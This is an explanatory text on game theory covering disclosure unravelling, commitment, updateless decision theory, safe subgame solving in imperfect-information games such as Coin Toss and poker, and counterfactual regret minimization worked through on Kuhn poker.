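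The game isn't zero-sum, because both players save 25 cents when the holder shows a low card instead of hiding it among the high ones. If the guesser wanted to make the holder lose, the guesser would announce 1 every time, and showing a card would make no difference.

Squaring p also matters. If the holder lost p dollars instead of p², an honest guesser would cost the holder 50 cents on average under any strategy, because correct beliefs must average out to the true proportion of high cards. Showing low cards would lower the loss in half of the deals and raise it by the same amount in the other half. With p², a guess of 1 costs the holder more than twice as much as a guess of 1/2, so the holder gains by keeping the guesser uncertain.

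### Why silence gives the card away

A holder who can't commit to silence will show low cards. If the guesser expects silence, a holder with a low card saves 25 cents by showing it. Once some holders do this, silence becomes stronger evidence of a high card, so the remaining holders with low cards gain more by showing theirs. This continues until silence means a high card for certain.

Economists call this *unravelling* and know it mainly from studies of what sellers tell their customers. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing, or say something vague such as "at least six", but may not lie. Suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely and buyers at first assume an unlabelled box contains the average, 50. Sellers with more than 50 apples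 then label their boxes. The unlabelled boxes now average 25, so sellers with more than 25 label theirs too, and so on down to the empty box. By the same logic, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom proved a general version for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold but not falsify them. Whatever the data are, the salesman can report everything, so anything he reports instead must leave the buyer with at least as high an estimate of quality as the full truth would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy has estimates that are right on average, and since they are never too low, they can't be too high either. The buyer therefore learns everything relevant. The same argument applies to the card game with the direction reversed, since the holder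 wants a low estimate.

Milgrom points out that the sales game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the buyer resolves to ignore whatever the salesman reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. In the card game, the guesser could likewise resolve to announce 1/2 even after seeing a low card. The holder then gains nothing by showing a low card and never does, so the guesser loses nothing by this resolution. Milgrom considers such behaviour unreasonable and uses *sequential equilibrium*, a stricter concept from David Kreps and Robert Wilson, which requires the buyer to respond sensibly to every report the salesman could make. Garrabrant's game rules out such behaviour by stipulating that the guesser always gives an honest probability.

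Unravelling also requires the audience to know that the silent party has something to tell. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can detect when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom suggests relaxing this assumption by letting the amount of data vary in a way the buyer can't check. Even when the buyer knows the amount, disclosure may be partial if the buyer can take in only a few facts. Milgrom shows that there is then an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses another exception, in which a firm is unsure what its audience would like to hear.

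Disclosure doesn't fully unravel in experiments either. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and that they predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. With receivers like these, a holder who shows low cards would lose less than a dollar by staying silent with a high one, so there is less reason to hide low cards.

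### What a commitment is worth

The holder would pay up to 25 cents before the deal for a way to guarantee silence, such as a sealed envelope that keeps the card out of the holder's reach until the guesser has announced p. An agency that answers every question about secret operations with "we can neither confirm nor deny" is trying to do something similar with a rule, which protects its secrets only if the agency also gives that answer when it has nothing to hide.

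Kroer (2022), in *Lecture Note 16*, gives an example with an inspector and somebody who might cheat. The first number in each cell is the inspector's payoff and the second is the other player's:

| | Cheat | Don't cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −6, −9 | −1, 0 |
| Don't inspect | −10, +1 | 0, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the inspector inspects with probability 1/10 and the other player cheats with probability 1/5. The inspector averages −2. Now let the inspector commit publicly to the same 1/10. The other player is indifferent, and if they settle the tie by not cheating, the inspector averages −0.1. (An inspector who doesn't want to rely on that can inspect slightly more often.)

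The inspector's probabilities haven't changed, but the commitment has removed the other player's reason to cheat. When there is no cheating, though, each inspection just loses the inspector a point. The inspector would rather skip it, just as the holder would rather show a low card. If the other player expected the inspector to skip it, they would again have a reason to cheat.

Kroer proves that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The card game and the inspection game show how much a leader can gain by committing when the players' interests are only partly opposed.

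### Whether to hide the low card anyway

Suppose the holder has made no commitment, will play only once, and is looking at a low card. The guesser is in another room, so can't read the holder's face, but is very good at working out how the holder thinks. Garrabrant posed this problem to readers interested in *decision theory*, the study of how to choose well, and they disagree about the answer.

The argument for hiding the card rests on evaluating the whole strategy before the deal. Compared with showing low cards, always hiding the card costs the holder 25 cents if it is low and saves 75 cents if it is high. A guesser who understands the holder will know whether they would show a low card, so the holder can't show low cards and still save the 75 cents on high ones. *Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, generalizes this reasoning to say that a player should always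 act according to the best strategy chosen in advance, even after learning something that makes another action look better.

*Counterfactual mugging*, a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov, is the usual test case. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the player $10,000, but only if the player would have handed over the $100 on tails. Being willing to pay is worth (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950 on average, but a player who hears the request knows that the coin landed tails.

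The opposing argument starts from the fact that the card is low. Silence cannot earn the holder the 75 cents, because the high card never came up, and the holder made no promise. Perhaps a holder who could have made a binding promise should have done so, but that is a reason to regret not making it, not to act as if it had been made.

*Two Types of Updatelessness*, a post from the same discussions, explains why this case is harder than some related ones. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the chooser to leave behind a thousand dollars in an open one. People who leave the thousand get the million, so the gain goes to the person who made the choice. In counterfactual mugging, as in the card game, the gain goes to a possible self that the chooser knows doesn't exist, and its size depends on the odds the chooser assigned beforehand.

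One reply in that discussion is based on consistency over time. Ordinary expected-value reasoning implies that someone who expects to face counterfactual mugging tomorrow, and can change today how they will act, should make themselves willing to pay. So anyone who follows the rule of choosing by the present situation should, by that same rule, abandon it when they can. Critics accept this for future games but object that it doesn't apply to a player who has never considered the problem and is already holding the card.

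Defenders answer that anyone considering the question now has yet to face most of the cases they will ever meet, and so should adopt a general rule. Critics reply that calling the rule better "on average" is circular, because the average includes the deals whose relevance is in dispute. They add that giving up $100 for a coin toss that went the other way may be tolerable, but few people would have a hand cut off for one. Some defenders concede that a few refusals needn't be irrational, as long as the player eventually learns to pay.

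A variant of the mugging is meant to avoid the circularity. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the person would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays therefore gains $9,900 either way. But because this gain comes in the situation that actually occurs, a critic can accept the argument for paying and still show the low card in the card game.

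Judging a choice from an earlier point of view also requires deciding how much the player knew then. This is easy in the card game, where the odds are part of the rules. *Two Types of Updatelessness* gives a harder case, in which the mugging depends on a mathematical fact, such as whether a large number is prime, instead of a coin. A player who chooses a strategy before doing any arithmetic may choose badly, but after too much arithmetic the player will already know the answer. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that players who later think of possibilities they had never considered can't in general both follow the strategy that was best in advance and remain safe from exploitation.

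The case for hiding the card seems strong for someone choosing a rule before play, but weak for someone who never adopted one. Even when the rule is chosen in advance, the case depends on the guesser's skill. Suppose the guesser judges whether the holder hides low cards or shows them, is right with probability a, and acts on that judgement with full confidence. A holder who hides every card loses 25 cents if the guesser is right and a dollar otherwise, an average of 1 − 3a/4 dollars. A holder who shows low cards loses nothing with those, and with a high card loses a dollar if the guesser is right and 25 cents otherwise, an average of (1 + 3a)/8 dollars over both cards. Hiding is therefore better only if the guesser is right more than 7/9 of the time.

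## A coin game that cannot be solved one part at a time

In stormy fate, the defender runs from two out of every three fleets because this makes sailing through a storm worth −11 to the attacker, the same as attacking by land. If the city had weaker walls, a land attack would be worth more to the attacker, and the defender would have to run from fleets more often. The walls play no part in a sea battle but still affect how often the defender should run, so nobody could work out how to respond to a fleet by studying sea battles alone.

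A chess player can study an endgame on its own. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a small game called Coin Toss to explain why this approach fails when information is hidden, and what a program can do about it.

A coin lands Heads or Tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees the result. Player 1 then sells the coin or plays. Player 1 gains $0.50 by selling if the coin landed Heads and loses $0.50 by selling if it landed Tails. If player 1 plays, player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong. Player 2 can also forfeit, which gives player 1 a dollar. Forfeiting is never a good idea, but the option will matter later.

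Suppose player 2 says Heads with probability g and Tails otherwise. Playing then earns player 1 an average of 1 − 2g when the coin is Heads and 2g − 1 when it is Tails. In each case, player 1 compares this average with what selling would earn and chooses the better option.

| Player 2 says Heads | Playing Heads earns | Playing Tails earns | Player 1's best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | +1 | −1 | 0.25 |
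| 1/4 of the time | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1/2 of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always | −1 | +1 | 0.75 |

Player 1's best average payoff is the distance between g and 1/4. Player 1 can guarantee an average of 0 by selling every coin, so player 2 cannot do better than g = 1/4. The distance is therefore also player 2's exploitability.

If the sale prices are swapped, so that Heads sells for −0.50 and Tails for +0.50, player 2 should guess Heads three quarters of the time. Player 1 then earns no more by playing than by selling, whichever way the coin landed. If player 2 still guessed Heads only a quarter of the time, as before the swap, they could lose an average of 50 cents per game. Player 2's best strategy changes even though the guessing part of the game has the same moves and payoffs as before, and player 2 guesses only when player 1 has decided not to sell.

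The guessing part is a *subgame*, a part of the game that follows some point and shares no information set with the rest. It must contain both "Heads, play" and "Tails, play", because player 2 cannot tell them apart.

### The value of an information set

To decide what to guess, player 2 needs to know how likely each side of the coin is after player 1 plays. Brown and Sandholm define the value of an information set I for player i as

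vᵢ(I) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) vᵢ(h) / Σ π₋ᵢ(h),

where both sums run over the histories h in I. Here vᵢ(h) is the average payoff from h onward, and π₋ᵢ(h) is the counterfactual reach probability, the part of the reach probability that chance and the other players supply. The value is therefore an average over the histories the player might be in, with the counterfactual reach probabilities as weights. (Some researchers leave out the division, so that the value also reflects how likely the others are to let play get there. Counterfactual regret minimization learns from values of that kind.)

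Applying the formula requires a strategy for each player. In a large game, these strategies usually come from a *blueprint*, a rough strategy for the whole game that a program computes in advance. Brown and Sandholm use a deliberately poor blueprint for Coin Toss. Player 1 plays three quarters of the time with Heads and half the time with Tails. Player 2 says Heads half the time, says Tails a quarter of the time and forfeits the remaining quarter.

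For player 2, the weights are 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 for "Heads, play" and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for "Tails, play". Dividing by their sum, 5/8, gives beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4. Saying Heads is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 to player 2, saying Tails is worth −0.20, and forfeiting is worth −1. The blueprint's own mix of the three comes to

1/2 × 0.20 − 1/4 × 0.20 − 1/4 × 1 = −0.20.

By this calculation, player 2 can gain 40 cents each time player 1 plays by saying Heads every time.

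### Trusting the blueprint too far

Replacing the blueprint's estimates in this way is called *unsafe subgame solving*. The program keeps the blueprint's probabilities for the possible starting states of the subgame fixed, solves the subgame as a separate game that begins with a random draw from those probabilities, and plays the solution.

If player 1 follows the blueprint, this earns player 2 an average of 3/16 of a dollar per game, instead of a loss of 1/16. But if player 1 notices, they can sell every Heads for 50 cents and play every Tails for a dollar, which averages 75 cents per game. The blueprint was less exploitable, because the same strategy against it would earn player 1 an average of 50 cents per game: 50 cents for selling Heads and an average of 50 cents for playing Tails.

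The problem would remain even with a better blueprint. In every equilibrium of Coin Toss, player 1 plays equally often with Heads and with Tails. Unless player 1 always sells, player 2 should therefore believe the two sides are equally likely, and every guessing strategy averages 0. A program that solves the subgame with these correct beliefs may always guess Heads, because that scores the same as guessing Heads a quarter of the time, even though only the latter is safe.

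Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013) make the same point with rock-paper-scissors in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*. Always playing rock is a best response to an opponent who chooses each move with equal probability, but it loses every round if that opponent switches to always playing paper.

The beliefs describe what player 1 did before the subgame, but player 1 could have acted differently. A safe method must ensure that player 2's new strategy doesn't give player 1 a reason to enter the subgame with different coins.

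### Letting the opponent opt out

Burch and colleagues were the first to find a method with such a guarantee. They originally wanted to save memory by letting a program throw away its strategy for a subgame, keep only a short summary, and rebuild an equally good strategy when play reached that subgame. For each of the opponent's information sets at the start of the subgame, the summary records the most the opponent could earn from there against the old strategy.

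In Coin Toss these numbers are 0 for Heads and 0.50 for Tails, because those are player 1's averages from playing against the blueprint. The program then builds a slightly larger game around the subgame:

1. Chance picks Heads or Tails in proportion to player 1's counterfactual reach probabilities, which are 1/2 each. The blueprint's 3/4 and 1/2 drop out, because player 1 could change them.
2. Player 1 sees the coin and either opts out, taking 0 with Heads or 0.50 with Tails, or enters the subgame.
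3. If player 1 enters, player 2 guesses as usual.

Player 1 can guarantee at least the old values by opting out, and player 2 can prevent anything higher by falling back on the blueprint. In any solution, entering therefore earns player 1 no more than opting out, whichever side the coin lands on. Burch and colleagues prove that the exploitability of the whole strategy does not rise if none of the opponent's values at the start of a subgame rises.

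To limit player 1's expected payoff to 0 with Heads and 0.50 with Tails, player 2 must say Heads at least half the time and Tails at least a quarter of the time. Any strategy that does both is a solution, including the blueprint, which forfeits a quarter of the time. Without forfeits, player 2 can say Heads anywhere from 1/2 to 3/4 of the time, and player 1's best average payoff is between 0.25 and 0.50, depending on that frequency. The method guarantees that player 2 does no worse than before, but it doesn't require any improvement.

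*Maxmargin*, which Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, introduced, looks for the largest improvement that it can guarantee everywhere. The *margin* of an information set is the opponent's old value minus the new one, and the program makes the smallest margin as large as possible. In Coin Toss, the margin is 0 − (1 − 2g) = 2g − 1 for Heads and 0.50 − (2g − 1) = 1.50 − 2g for Tails. Raising g increases the margin for Heads and reduces the one for Tails, so the best compromise makes them equal:

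2g − 1 = 1.50 − 2g, which gives g = 5/8.

Both margins are then 0.25. Player 1 responds by selling Heads for 0.50 and playing Tails for 0.25, an average of 3/8. That is better for player 2 than the blueprint, which gives player 1 an average of 1/2, but player 2 would have done better still by saying Heads half the time, which the plain opt-out game also allows.

Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) show in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* that a plain opt-out game can have solutions that are less exploitable in the full game than anything Maxmargin finds. Researchers had long believed that Maxmargin was simply the better method. The plain game usually has infinitely many solutions, and the difficulty is choosing among them. When player 1 always opts out, player 2's guesses don't affect the result of the opt-out game, so player 2 can even forfeit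 without doing worse in it.

One proposed fix makes the opponent enter the subgame with a tiny probability at each information set, proportional to how often the blueprint would reach that set. Player 2 then has a reason to play sensibly without losing the guarantee. In three benchmark games, this matched or improved on the unrefined solutions, sometimes cutting exploitability by more than half. The fix would not help much in Coin Toss. The blueprint plays Heads more often than Tails, so player 2 would say Heads as often as the opt-out values allow, which is 3/4 of the time. This eliminates the forfeits, but player 1 can still average 0.50.

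### Counting what the opponent gave up

All these methods are designed to limit what player 1 can earn by playing when the coin lands Heads, but player 1 would rather sell in that case. Player 2 could let player 1 earn as much as 0.50 from playing with Heads without losing anything, and use that freedom to defend against player 1 playing with Tails.

Brown and Sandholm's *Reach subgame solving* uses this. Under the blueprint, player 1 gives up a sale worth 0.50 for a subgame worth 0 by playing Heads. Brown and Sandholm call the difference a *gift*, and their method adds it to the opt-out payoff for Heads, which rises from 0 to 0.50. The payoff for Tails stays at 0.50, since playing Tails was already better than selling it. When Maxmargin is applied with these payoffs, the margins become 2g − 0.50 and 1.50 − 2g. They are equal at g = 1/2, and player 1's best average falls to 0.25.

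This still isn't the best answer, g = 1/4. (Brown and Sandholm's discussion of Reach solving accidentally swaps the 1/4 and the 3/4.) The remaining error comes from the opt-out payoff for Tails, which depends on how bad the blueprint's guessing strategy was. If the program had the equilibrium value of playing Tails, −0.50, it could use +0.50 and −0.50 as the opt-out payoffs for Heads and Tails. Holding Heads to +0.50 requires g to be at least 1/4 and holding Tails to −0.50 requires it to be at most 1/4, so only the equilibrium strategy, g = 1/4, satisfies both.

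| How player 2 chooses | Says Heads | Player 1's best average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 (and forfeits 1/4) | 1/2 |
| Unsafe solving | always | 3/4 |
| Opt-out re-solving, without forfeits | 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| Maxmargin with Reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Opt-out at equilibrium values | 1/4 | 0 |

A program must not use the same gift twice. Suppose a public coin toss sends play to one of two identical guessing games, and player 2 originally says Heads half the time in both. A program that re-solves only one of them could say Tails every time there. Playing Heads would then earn $1 in that game and $0 in the other, an average of $0.50, which is no better than selling. But a program that re-solves every subgame it meets would say Tails every time in both, and playing Heads would always earn $1. Brown and Sandholm therefore limit the total increase in player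 1's expected payoff across all the subgames to the size of the gift.

The gift may also not exist. If selling leads to another subgame that the program would re-solve too, a sale may be worth less than it is under the blueprint. For their strongest guarantee, Brown and Sandholm count only gifts they can be sure of, such as those from moves that end the game immediately.

### What the repairs achieve in poker

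Brown and Sandholm tested the methods on a shortened form of no-limit hold'em with two rounds of betting, the second after the three shared cards of the *flop*. It is small enough for them to calculate exploitability exactly. For each betting sequence, a player has about 1.29 million information sets after the flop. Their blueprints sorted these into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups and played every member of a group the same way. The program then re-solved the game from the flop onward without the grouping. In the larger of two versions of this game, the exploitabilities were as follows, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game, or mbb/g:

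| | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Opt-out re-solving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Maxmargin with Reach | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Opt-out at estimated values | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 |

Unsafe solving did better than every method with a guarantee when the blueprint was poor, but it made the best blueprint almost ten times more exploitable. Its good results elsewhere don't justify trusting it, because such a failure would go undetected in a program that cannot calculate its own exploitability.

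The Reach adjustment made little difference here because each gift had to be split across 1,755 possible flops. Some of those subgames gained nothing from their share, while others would have benefited from more. When Brown and Sandholm gave every flop the full gift, which weakens the guarantee, exploitability fell in all three columns.

The last row replaces the blueprint's values with estimates of what the opponent would earn if both sides played well. This removes the guarantee of doing no worse than the blueprint, but the estimates can be good even when the strategy that produces them is not. In one test, Brown and Sandholm solved a simplified game 0.02% of the size of the real one. A best response could beat the resulting strategy for player 1 by 112 mbb/g, but the estimate of player 2's expected winnings was 35 mbb/g, close to the true figure of 37.

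A program can also make mistakes by treating estimates as exact. Suppose the opponent's opt-out payoffs are estimated at 1 with one hand and 10 with another. A program that must keep the opponent from getting more than either amount will choose a strategy that gives the opponent 0.99 and 9.99 over one that gives 1.01 and 0, although the second is far better if the estimates are slightly off. Brown and Sandholm addressed this by drawing each opt-out payoff at random from a range around the estimate. With 30,000 groups, this reduced exploitability from 30.1 to 10.5.

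Another protection is to keep the new strategy close to the blueprint. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) prove that a learning method that penalizes a strategy for its distance from the blueprint limits how much exploitability can increase. The limit is tighter when the blueprint is better or the penalty is larger. This bound applies to solving the whole game. A program that uses the penalty in one subgame can still be more exploitable than the bound allows, although they argue that the change should be small if the blueprint is strong.

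### Why one number per position is not enough

In most large games, a program cannot search to the end, even from the middle of the game. A chess program instead looks some moves ahead and uses a *value function* to estimate how good each resulting position is for the player. If the estimates were perfect, this search would find the best move.

Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show what goes wrong with hidden information by changing one rule of rock-paper-scissors. If either player chooses scissors, the winner gains 2 points instead of 1 and the loser loses 2. In equilibrium, both players choose rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20% of the time. Against an opponent who does this, player 1's moves earn

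- rock: −0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0
- paper: 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0
- scissors: −0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.

If a program plays as player 1, looks one move ahead and replaces everything after that move with its equilibrium value, it calculates that each of the three moves is worth 0. Always choosing scissors then looks as good as the equilibrium mix, but an opponent who noticed would play rock and win 2 points every time. The values of 0 are correct only while the opponent plays the three moves with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the opponent's best reply depends on how often player 1 chooses each move.

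So the program has to ask what player 1's whole mix is worth, once player 2 has chosen the best reply to it:

| Player 1's rock, paper, scissors | Player 2's best reply | Player 1's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | any | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | paper | −0.6 |
| 1, 0, 0 | paper | −1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | rock | −2 |

Brown works out the second row in *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* and points out that rock, unlike the mix, has no definite value on its own.

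The mix is an example of a *range*, which gives the probability of each private hand or hidden state that a player might hold, given that player's strategy and the moves so far. In Coin Toss, player 1's range after playing is the probability b that the coin shows Heads. The value of the guessing game can't be calculated without b. Player 2 wins 2b − 1 dollars on average by guessing Heads and 1 − 2b by guessing Tails, so player 2's best guess is worth $0.20 at the blueprint's b = 0.6, nothing at b = 0.5, and $1 if player 1 plays only when the coin lands on one particular side.

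When both players have secrets, the value function needs both ranges as well as the public information. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains why this is sufficient by imagining a card game with a referee. Each player receives one of 52 cards, but only the referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability that they would fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the actual card. Both players then use Bayes' theorem to update the probability that the player holds each card. They always know the same things, so this is a game of perfect information, in which a position consists of the public moves and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. Every position has a single value for each player when both play perfectly.

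The referee's game is equivalent to the original only if each player knows the other's strategy. A real opponent does not reveal their strategy, so unsafe solving remains dangerous even with ranges. A program still needs a way to handle an opponent who reached the position by playing differently than it assumed.

For the opt-out game, the output must also include the opponent's value for each private hand, rather than a single number. These values can change abruptly even when the overall value hardly changes. If player 2 assigns Heads a probability of 0.51, the best guess is always Heads, so playing is worth −1 to player 1 with Heads and +1 with Tails. At 0.49, the best guess is always Tails and the two values swap. Player 2's average payoff is 0.02 in both cases. Schmid shows that such jumps happen only at critical points, such as 0.5 in this game, and that near them some strategy only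 slightly worse than the best keeps the old values almost unchanged.

In two-player hold'em, each player can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards before any shared cards appear. The two players' ranges therefore take 2,652 probabilities, while a list of every way to deal both hands would have more than 1.6 million entries. Schmid explains that the ranges lose no information, because each player's actions can depend only on that player's own cards and the rules fix the probabilities of the deal.

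*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) identifies two sources of design errors in learned value functions. A network that receives only the public moves has to score something with no definite value, and a network that receives the player's actual card scores a position that the opponent cannot respond to. In *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019), Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues prove that, in general, a value function needs at least as much context as the public information provides. They also trained networks on ranges in three games, and search produced strategies with low exploitability only when the network was close to optimal.

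Brown, Sandholm and Amos avoid the need for ranges as inputs by giving the opponent a final choice where the search stops. The opponent picks one of several strategies for the rest of the game, and must pick the same one at all histories they cannot tell apart. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, offering "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" restores the missing information, and the program finds 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 again. Poker has far too many strategies to list, but fewer than ten were enough for strong play. The opponent chooses separately at each information set, so ten options at a hundred information sets allow 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

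Programs that re-solve during a hand of no-limit hold'em use versions of both approaches. Neither is necessary in chess, because both players see the board and each range contains a single possibility. The public information is the position itself, and the list of values contains only one number.

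## How counterfactual regret minimization learns three-card poker

The indifference method solves Kuhn poker quickly because we can work out beforehand which decisions need randomness. Nobody can do that by hand for a game with millions of information sets. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) doesn't require knowing this in advance. It starts with two players who choose every action with equal probability and has them play each other repeatedly. After each iteration, it shifts probability toward the actions that would have earned more.

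### Regret matching

The rule for shifting probability is called *regret matching*, and Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced it in 2000. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains it with the example of a player who chose rock and lost to paper. Paper would have earned 1 point more than rock, and scissors 2 points more, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2. The player now chooses each move with a probability proportional to its regret, so they play paper 1/3 of the time and scissors 2/3.

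Suppose the opponent plays rock next. The new mix earns 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average, while rock would have earned 0, paper 1 and scissors −1. The regrets for this round are 1/3, 4/3 and −2/3. Adding them to the old regrets gives totals of 1/3, 7/3 and 4/3, so the next mix is 1/12 rock, 7/12 paper and 1/3 scissors. If a total is negative, the player gives that move probability 0. If no total is positive, the player chooses all moves equally often.

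The totals grow slowly because a mix has no regret toward itself. Weighting the second round's regrets by the probabilities in use gives 1/3 × 4/3 − 2/3 × 2/3 = 0. Those probabilities were proportional to the old totals, so the new regrets are at right angles to the old totals, and Pythagoras's theorem applies. The squares of the old totals sum to 5, those of the new regrets to 7/3, and those of the new totals to exactly 22/3. When some totals are negative, the squares of the positive ones grow by no more than this. With n actions whose payoffs differ by at most Δ in any round, it follows that after T rounds

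average regret ≤ Δ√n / √T.

For rock-paper-scissors this is 2√3/√T, which is less than 0.035 points per round after 10,000 rounds. Neller and Lanctot point out that an opponent who knows the rule can predict each mix and exploit it. But whatever the opponent plays, some fixed move would have at least broken even over the whole match, so the opponent cannot win more than 0.035 points per round on average over those 10,000 rounds.

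### What one decision is worth

Regret matching could handle Kuhn poker by treating each pure strategy as an action, but the number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the number of information sets. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, instead run a separate copy of regret matching at every information set. Each copy needs a payoff for its own decision, but the game's result also depends on the players' other decisions.

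Their answer is the counterfactual value. For player i, information set I and action a, it is

vᵢ(I, a) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) vᵢ(h, a),

where the sum runs over the histories h in I. Here vᵢ(h, a) is the player's average payoff from taking a at h and following the current strategies afterward, and π₋ᵢ(h) is the counterfactual reach probability. Unlike the values in Coin Toss, this one is not divided by the total weight.

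In each iteration, CFR does the following at every information set:

1. Calculate the counterfactual value of each action.
2. Subtract the average of these values under the current strategy σ, which gives the regret for each action: r(I, a) = vᵢ(I, a) − Σ σ(I, b) vᵢ(I, b), summed over all actions b.
3. Add this regret to a running total, R(I, a).
4. Set the next strategy to σ(I, a) = R⁺(I, a) / Σ R⁺(I, b), where R⁺ is the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If no total is positive, make all actions equally likely.

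The largest total at an information set, divided by the number of iterations, is its *immediate counterfactual regret*.

### The first iteration

In this example, both players start Kuhn poker by choosing each available action half the time, and they update their strategies simultaneously. If player 1 bets with a Jack, player 2 folds half the time and calls half the time, so the bet is worth (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 to player 1. If player 1 checks, player 2 checks half the time and wins 1. Player 2 bets the other half of the time, and player 1 then loses 1 by folding or 2 by calling. Checking is therefore worth (−1 − 1.5)/2 = −1.25.

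The same calculation for all three cards gives:

| Player 1's card | Betting | Checking | Current average | Regret for not betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.875 | 0.375 |
| Queen | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| King | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.375 |

These figures assume that player 1 already holds the card. The counterfactual weight for each card is 1/3, because chance deals it to player 1 a third of the time and player 2 has not acted yet. The total regret is therefore 0.375 × 1/3 = 0.125 for not betting and −0.125 for not checking. Because only the regret for not betting is positive, player 1 will bet with every card in the second iteration, including the Jack.

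This is far too much bluffing, but it is a sensible reply to an opponent who folds half of their Kings. Player 2 also adjusts after the first iteration, folding every Jack to a bet and calling with every Queen and King. After a check, player 2 bets every card, because player 1 had been folding half the time. If player 1 checks and then faces a bet, player 1 now folds a Jack and calls with a Queen or a King.

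### The second iteration and the branches it skips

Bluffing with a Jack now loses 2 every time, because a Queen and a King both call. Checking loses only 1, because player 1 folds to the bet that follows. The regret for not checking is 1 × 1/3, which changes the totals as follows:

| Iteration | Player 1 bets a Jack | Total for betting afterward | Total for checking afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
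| 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | −1/8 |
| 2 | always | 1/8 | 5/24 |
| 3 | 3/8 | −1/12 | 1/3 |
| 4 | never | | |

Player 1 will eventually bluff again, because without bluffs every bet that player 2 faces while holding the Queen comes from a King, so calling loses 2 and folding loses only 1. Player 2's total regret for not folding the Queen therefore rises until it becomes positive. Player 2 then starts to fold, and bluffing earns more again. This takes several iterations because the total regret is −23/48 after three iterations and can rise by at most 1/6 per iteration.

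In the second iteration, player 1 never checks a Jack, so play never reaches the information set "Jack, check, facing a bet". CFR still updates the regrets there because the counterfactual weight excludes player 1's own part of the reach probability, which is 0. The weight is 1/3, since player 1 receives a Jack a third of the time and player 2 would bet with every card after a check. Calling would lose one chip more than folding, so the total regret for calling falls by 1/3, from −1/12 to −5/12, while the total for folding stays at 1/12.

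These totals let us compare player 1's results with those of a strategy it never used. Suppose player 1 had checked every Jack and then called in both iterations. With a Jack, it would have lost 1.5 on average instead of 0.875 in the first iteration, and 2 in the second, the same as bluffing. Since player 1 has a Jack a third of the time, this strategy would have lost an extra 0.625/3 = 5/24 of a chip over both iterations. Adding the total for checking to the total for then calling gives the same answer, 5/24 − 5/12 = −5/24.

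If CFR also multiplied each regret by the player's own reach probability, the total for calling would be only −1/24. The first iteration's regret would be halved, because player 1 checked half the time, and the second's would not count. The sum would be 5/24 − 1/24 = 1/6, so checking and calling with a Jack would look like an improvement although it loses money.

A learner with these weights could also get stuck. Suppose that, in the second iteration, player 1's strategy is to fold a King after checking and facing a bet. Checking the King would then be worth −1 and betting it 1.5. Checking and calling would be worth 2, but as long as player 1 never checks, the own part is 0 and the learner never corrects the mistake of folding. With counterfactual weights, calling gains 3 × 1/3 = 1 in regret in each such iteration.

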